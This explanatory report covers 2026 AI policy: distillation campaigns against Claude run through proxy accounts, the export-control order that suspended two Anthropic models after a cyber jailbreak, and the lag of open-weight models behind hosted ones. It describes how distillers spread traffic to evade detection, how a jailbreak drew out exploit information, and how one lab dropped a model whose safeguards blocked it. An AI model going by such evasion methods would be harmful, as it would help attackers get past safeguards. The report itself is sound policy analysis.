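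The traffic is much harder to recognise when a network spreads it thinly across many accounts. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, well within normal use. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of more than 800 each. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

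Moonshot's and DeepSeek's relays also gave Claude to people who did not know they were using it. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army, uploaded surveillance data to check whether a person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed to Claude the work of someone handling data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. The country blocks are supposed to exclude both users. The relays also exposed these users' confidential data to an American company, probably without their knowledge.

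The US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names five of the seven companies Anthropic accused and adds StepFun. It reports that these companies also copied OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. It alleges that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mostly concerns the older Opus models.

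The agencies' chronology is unreliable in places. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). When the US government accused Moonshot in July, China rejected the claim and said its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US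 claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

### How much ability transfers

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much these campaigns improved Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither set of disclosures quantifies distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer customers and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy data it had already collected.

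Anthropic has run its own study of distillation and reports large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. This finding matters most for non-proliferation, since it means that blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to stop a distiller from gaining dangerous abilities. But Anthropic gave no figures for these gains, and it has an interest in the result.

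The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the six companies' AI development. They argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. Researchers at the Brookings Institution are more cautious and, according to Just Security, think distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with far less computing power. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, but that gap reflects chips, talent and original research as well as copying.

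The laboratories' behaviour suggests that they value the data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Some laboratories also used Claude for work other than distillation. Alibaba, for instance, used it to help build training environments and research new model designs. A count of copied answers doesn't include this help, but cutting off access can at least interrupt it.

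One of Zhipu's campaigns shows that safeguards can protect a specific ability from being copied. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt and Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Strict safeguards therefore give a developer limited protection if a competitor sells a similar ability with weaker ones.

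The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. This could work better than a ban, which alerts distillers that they need new accounts. However, some distillers already test the quality of what they receive, and honest customers mistaken for distillers would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic has instead changed how it handles reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts have been unable to edit the messages that precede the reasoning, a common way of making the model reveal it.

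### Security and commercial motives

The blocks protect both national security and the companies' business. Anthropic gave both reasons for its ownership rule. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that Chinese subsidiaries could use Anthropic's models to compete with American and allied firms. In its June letter, the company warned that distillation would bring China closer to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and turn American investment into a "massive subsidy" for geopolitical competitors.

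The ownership rule is fairly good evidence that the security motive is sincere. According to TRT World, it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. It also excludes Chinese banks and manufacturers that would never build a rival model. A company interested only in sales could have kept those customers and banned distillation, as Google did.

The distillation campaigns are harder to separate from commerce. *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year. In its letter, Anthropic also complained about cheaper Chinese competitors. The company has long supported chip export controls, and it used the campaigns to defend them in its February disclosure. It argued that Chinese progress depended partly on copying and that copying at scale also needs advanced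 chips. That may be true, but it is also a convenient answer to critics who took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls had failed.

Fortune (2026) compared the accusations to Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The comparison weakens Anthropic's complaint about others copying its work, but it doesn't affect whether a distilled model without safeguards is dangerous.

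Commercial interest becomes a larger problem when competitors coordinate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now work together against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). Sharing details of proxy networks helps each company find accounts it would otherwise miss. But it also lets a few firms that sell the best models pool information about which customers to refuse, so a customer cut off by mistake may be unable to get a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic has asked the US government to clarify how antitrust law applies to this cooperation, and to penalise organisations that distil American models without permission.

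## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government had mostly left such blocks to the companies, but in June 2026 it imposed one itself through export controls, which let it forbid or license the supply of technology to foreign people and places. On 12 June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

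### From release to restoration

The table follows the timeline that Anthropic published when the controls ended, with events in Washington added from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns senior officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
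| 12 June | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce allows a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Relations between Anthropic and the authorities were already tense when Fable 5 came out. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had been letting selected organisations use its Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. In early June it added roughly 150 organisations without promptly telling the authorities, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Officials who checked the new names objected to a South Korean telephone company they suspected of links to China.

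Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Anthropic removed the company immediately when the White House asked, without any threat of export controls. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. It had seven employees there in 2024, but other companies in its parent group have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy.

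A few days later, Jassy warned officials that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into giving information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, sells access to Claude through its cloud and develops its own AI models. In several calls on the Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision.

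The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

### Why a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

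Export law defines a foreign person as an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company not incorporated in the United States. Under the order, a Brazilian with a green card in Chicago could have kept using Fable 5, but a German colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell such users apart, and no time to build one because the order took effect immediately.

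Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough either. Suppose an American bank gives its staff an internal program that sends their questions to Claude through the API. Anthropic sees only the bank's key, and only the bank can know which employee typed the question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that the restriction could also cover automated agents and products that pass foreign users' requests to the model.

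Anthropic could have quickly blocked traffic from particular countries, as it already did with China, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring those employees from the models might remove some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

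### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's fullest public explanation in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Amodei refused.

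Officials also gave other reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

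These worries need different remedies. A software fix might deal with the jailbreak, and removing a customer might deal with a leak through a Glasswing partner. Neither would have helped if the government mainly needed time to secure its own systems.

Anthropic's first response, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a much smaller problem. According to the statement, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. At that point the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company was relying on a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

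By 30 June Anthropic had examined Amazon's findings with Amazon and the government. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the previous year.

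Some outsiders supported this account. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts were designed for defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had talked to the technical staff involved, said that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Security researchers routinely write demonstration code of this kind to prove that a flaw is real, although an attacker can also use it as a starting point.

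CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both Fable 5's original safeguards and the version Anthropic later strengthened. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when Kessler was asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, the department treated safeguards as inadequate that its own testers thought were very strong.

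Anthropic's tests show that other models could match what Amazon found, but they don't show what a more persistent attacker might have got from Fable 5 with the same technique. The government has published neither its evaluation nor any evidence of Chinese access. Based on the public information, the jailbreak was minor, and a strong case for the order would have to rest on information that officials have kept secret.

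Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also led people to question the government's motives. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute.

### Whether export law reaches a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes a list of controlled items and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. To act faster, BIS can send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, without first asking for public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

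Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the second power, but calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented.

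In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His answer may be enough for the military-intelligence power, but it does not explain how the department could skip public notice under the other power.

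The order covered people in the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, so the order's legality depends on what a foreign user of a hosted model receives.

Rozenshtein considers the model weights the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary users. BIS also had no listed control on weights to enforce. The Biden administration had issued one in January 2025, in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule.

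Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. Rozenshtein therefore suggests that a model's output might count as technology if it contains attack code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without identifying any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they would help to make. An answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release.

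BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable 5 users receive neither. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Commerce's best reply might be that access to a model allows distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison weakens the distillation argument. The order's narrow scope also weakens it, because Chinese laboratories were getting much of their training data from older Claude models that the order did not cover.

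The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that it would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The bill mainly responds to Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through cloud services, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it could also affect how BIS treats AI models. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

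Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the House vote as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The vote is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since Congress sometimes passes a law only to settle a doubt. Even with the bill in force, Commerce would need to show that the model was a controlled item.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in America with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that no statute authorised the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

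### The terms of the models' return

Mythos 5 returned first because its users were already a small, known group. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter reserved his right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting when Fable 5 returned.

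The 30 June letter ended the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) adds that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

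Anthropic published its own list of changes and promises:

- It trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8.
- Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let government testers examine both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
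- It will tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order set up.
- It will create teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

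Anthropic also opened a channel for researchers to report jailbreaks and began creating a team to monitor such reports around the clock.

Only one of the five items on the list, the classifier, changed what users could do with Fable 5. The other four were about how Anthropic would work with the government, and partly extended testing arrangements that were nearly two years old. The list doesn't give Commerce a veto over Anthropic's releases, but the company now has to expect that a disagreement with the department could take its best product off the market again.

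### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

During Anthropic's negotiations, the administration got OpenAI to restrict a model without issuing an order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

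OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies had access when the preview opened on 26 June. OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. It complained that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and did not want it to become "the long-term default".

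CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the government had given the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed out that the June executive order bars any mandatory licensing of AI models.

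The official's description is legally accurate but leaves out the pressure on OpenAI, which had just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market. Kessler was more candid in July, telling Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary process. Restricting a model before release is at least less disruptive than withdrawing it. The delay of about two weeks did not break businesses' software because they had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

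### Whom the order kept out

Loveless sets out the best argument for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials think a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, and a hosted model can be restored once the facts are clear.

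The order did deny the models to some people the government worried about, since users in China who had got around Anthropic's own block lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. But they could still use Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7, both of which had the ability shown in Amazon's report. The order could not eliminate that ability, because a Chinese developer already had a model with it. It could only withhold any further abilities that Fable 5's safeguards might have failed to contain.

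The order's wording was also poorly suited to the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a British hospital from it. In practice the model went offline for everyone, which cut off such criminals but also every legitimate user. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was eroding its viability as a business.

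The order deprived security teams of a tool for finding flaws before attackers could. Stamos organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the administration to reverse it. Moussouris argued that no fix could remove the behaviour without making the model less useful to defenders. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support this argument. Abroad, the shutdown strengthened calls for countries to build AI that the US government could not switch off.

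The order may also have made export controls less effective. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that using them on one disfavoured company, without notice or published criteria, encourages other companies to comply selectively and look for loopholes. Developers may also become less willing to tell the government about weaknesses in their models. But the order produced results that persuasion had not. Amodei had refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and within three weeks of the order Anthropic had fixed the reported fault and promised the government early access to future models.

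The government had narrower options. It had got SK Telecom removed from Mythos days earlier by asking, and could have done the same with any other suspect partner. Commerce could have limited the licence requirement to particular countries if it was worried about their military intelligence. Anthropic could have enforced that at the account check, although it would have added little to the company's existing blocks. The most direct remedy for the jailbreak was to send more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Export law is awkward for this purpose because it regulates who receives a technology, not what a safeguard must block. But Commerce could exempt trusted users, as Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows, and could have done so for Mythos 5 from the start.

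Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical thresholds, using a temporary category in its list, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government. Rasser (2026) goes further in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposing an independent agency that could check an urgent claim about a model within 72 hours. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a fix and closer monitoring. The agency could temporarily restrict access if users could get past the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. It would have to justify any restriction in writing within 30 days or let it lapse. Under this scheme, Amazon's report would probably have led to a patch unless the government could produce evidence of something worse.

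## Open-weight models and how much time a cut-off buys

Withdrawing a hosted model keeps an ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. Once an open-weight model of equal ability is released, anyone can get it. The delay can be short, as the Beijing company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot could have suspended any user or withdrawn the model during the twelve days in between, but nobody has been able to do either since. The model is the earlier Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights, with much more training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

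The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. On three new ranges, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, but 148 days after Mythos 5's release, anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tests and that each successful attack cost about $42.

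Some hosted models are still well ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network that had no deliberately planted way in, and they did so on every completed run. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards for the test.

### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days only because another 29 days had passed.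 The best hosted model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, with open models six to seven months behind. Its October comparison (summarised by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) used a version of its capabilities index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open model at the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch warned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

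The two estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities and models. Epoch published its comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Both estimates also measure the lag up to their own publication date, so a model looks further behind the longer it has been out. GLM-5.3, for example, came out in August, only four to five months after the OpenAI models ranked on either side of it.

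Open models can lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI judged Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 to be level with a December 2025 model overall, but with a February 2026 model in cybersecurity. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be the better guide. At the other extreme, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that another Artificial Analysis index ranked the model above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

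AISI's figures are the most useful for judging a cut-off because they compare release dates and test attacks directly. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from cyber ranges, which AISI treated as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro is also between four and seven months.

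| Estimate | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months in October |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months at release |
| AISI, December | Cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months at release |

### Calculating the time bought

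Let *L* be the number of days between a hosted model's release and the publication of an open-weight model with the same ability. Let *a* be the hosted model's age in days when the cut-off begins, and *c* the number of days the cut-off lasts. The cut-off delays an attacker by at most the smaller of *c* and *L* − *a* days, or not at all if *L* − *a* is below zero. The delay may be shorter, since the attacker might get a new account or find another hosted model with weaker safeguards.

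Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January that is very good at finding software flaws, and denies it to an attacker from the first day. If the lag is 64 days, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability, the attacker can download an equivalent on 6 March. If it is 148 days, as on AISI's ranges, the attacker must wait until 29 May. Suppose also that a software company starts using the new model on 1 January and needs 90 days to find the flaws in its own product, write fixes and get customers to install them, so it finishes on 1 April. With the shorter lag, the attacker has 26 days to exploit the flaws. With the longer lag, the company finishes 58 days before the attacker can download an equivalent. If the company does nothing, the cut-off only postpones the attack.

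The June order gained much less time than the lag would have allowed. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, and the model returned 19 days later, so the order could have gained at most 19 days. It gained no time for the ability described in Amazon's report, because other available models already had that ability.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of defenders using the time. Anthropic announced it in April, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. It can also build complete attacks by itself, but it scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index, so the head start was at least four months.

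Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to work out attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who visited a malicious page. To benefit from a cut-off, defenders therefore have to deliver fixes faster as well as find flaws faster.

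### Unreleased models, stolen weights and edited training data

Defenders gain time if the developer gives them access before releasing the model. If the software company in the example had received private access on 1 November, it would have finished on 30 January, before either open model appeared. Withholding the model also prevents competitors from distilling it, which may lengthen the lag. The public figures omit this extra time because Raschka counts only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

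Theft shortens the wait. If somebody copies the weights on 20 January, the cut-off stops working against the thief as soon as they have the hardware to run the model. Getting that hardware may be hard for an individual, because a model with 3 trillion weights takes up about 3 terabytes even at one byte per weight. It is much easier for a government or a gang that can rent servers. Other attackers still have to wait unless the thief shares the file. An undetected theft is worse for defenders, because they may plan around a date in March when the attack could come in January.

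Developers of open models can also try to lengthen the lag for one dangerous ability. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
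|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Even a complete removal would not have helped much while a competitor offered a model that was better at attacks, and DeepSeek's open model beat the released Kimi on the same test.

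Moonshot's decision to release a weaker model than it had still matters because the company gave up the chance to advertise a large recovery in cyberattack ability. In July, before the new version, a British-American study had given Kimi K3 32.2% for that ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). If every leading open developer made deeper cuts, hosted and open models could be close in general ability but remain far apart in hacking.

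### Is nuclear non-proliferation the wrong model?

These short lags support an objection to treating AI like nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and can be counted by inspectors. Weights are information, so they can be copied without using up the original. Once Moonshot had published its file, nobody could contain it by guarding a stockpile or stopping a shipment. A country without enrichment plants may go decades without a bomb, while an attacker without access to Mythos 5 had to wait about five months.

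Another difference from nuclear material is that inspectors can distinguish civilian reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium, but nobody can distinguish a model for defenders from a model for attackers in this way. By June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were telling organisations to prepare for more capable attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to confine such abilities to benign users.

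Supporters of the comparison can reply that AI also has a scarce physical ingredient, since nobody can train a leading model without thousands of advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments track these chips for this reason. Nuclear controls have never been perfect either. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. A policy can be worthwhile if it delays some states and deters others.

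This reply is convincing for chips and for weights that a developer still keeps secret, but the comparison still fails for an ability that is already in a published model. A kill switch on a hosted model works more like an embargo on a product that competitors will soon sell, and its value depends on what people do before then. The same delay also helps more against some dangers than others. A company can repair a browser in weeks, but five months may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus. AISI warns that its estimates cover only cybersecurity, so the lag for biology may be different.

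### The dispute over publishing weights

If open models limit what a cut-off can achieve, the obvious response is to restrict them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the signatories of an open letter disagreed publicly over open weights in July 2026, and by autumn GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had made the disagreement more important.

People who favour publication point out that users of an open model don't depend on anyone's permission. The benefits AISI lists include keeping data private, adapting the model to one's own work and relying on a version that no provider can change or retire. Zhipu also presents its models as a defence. In Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company argues that an open world "must also have an open shield", and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 after its July break-in is good evidence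 for this argument.

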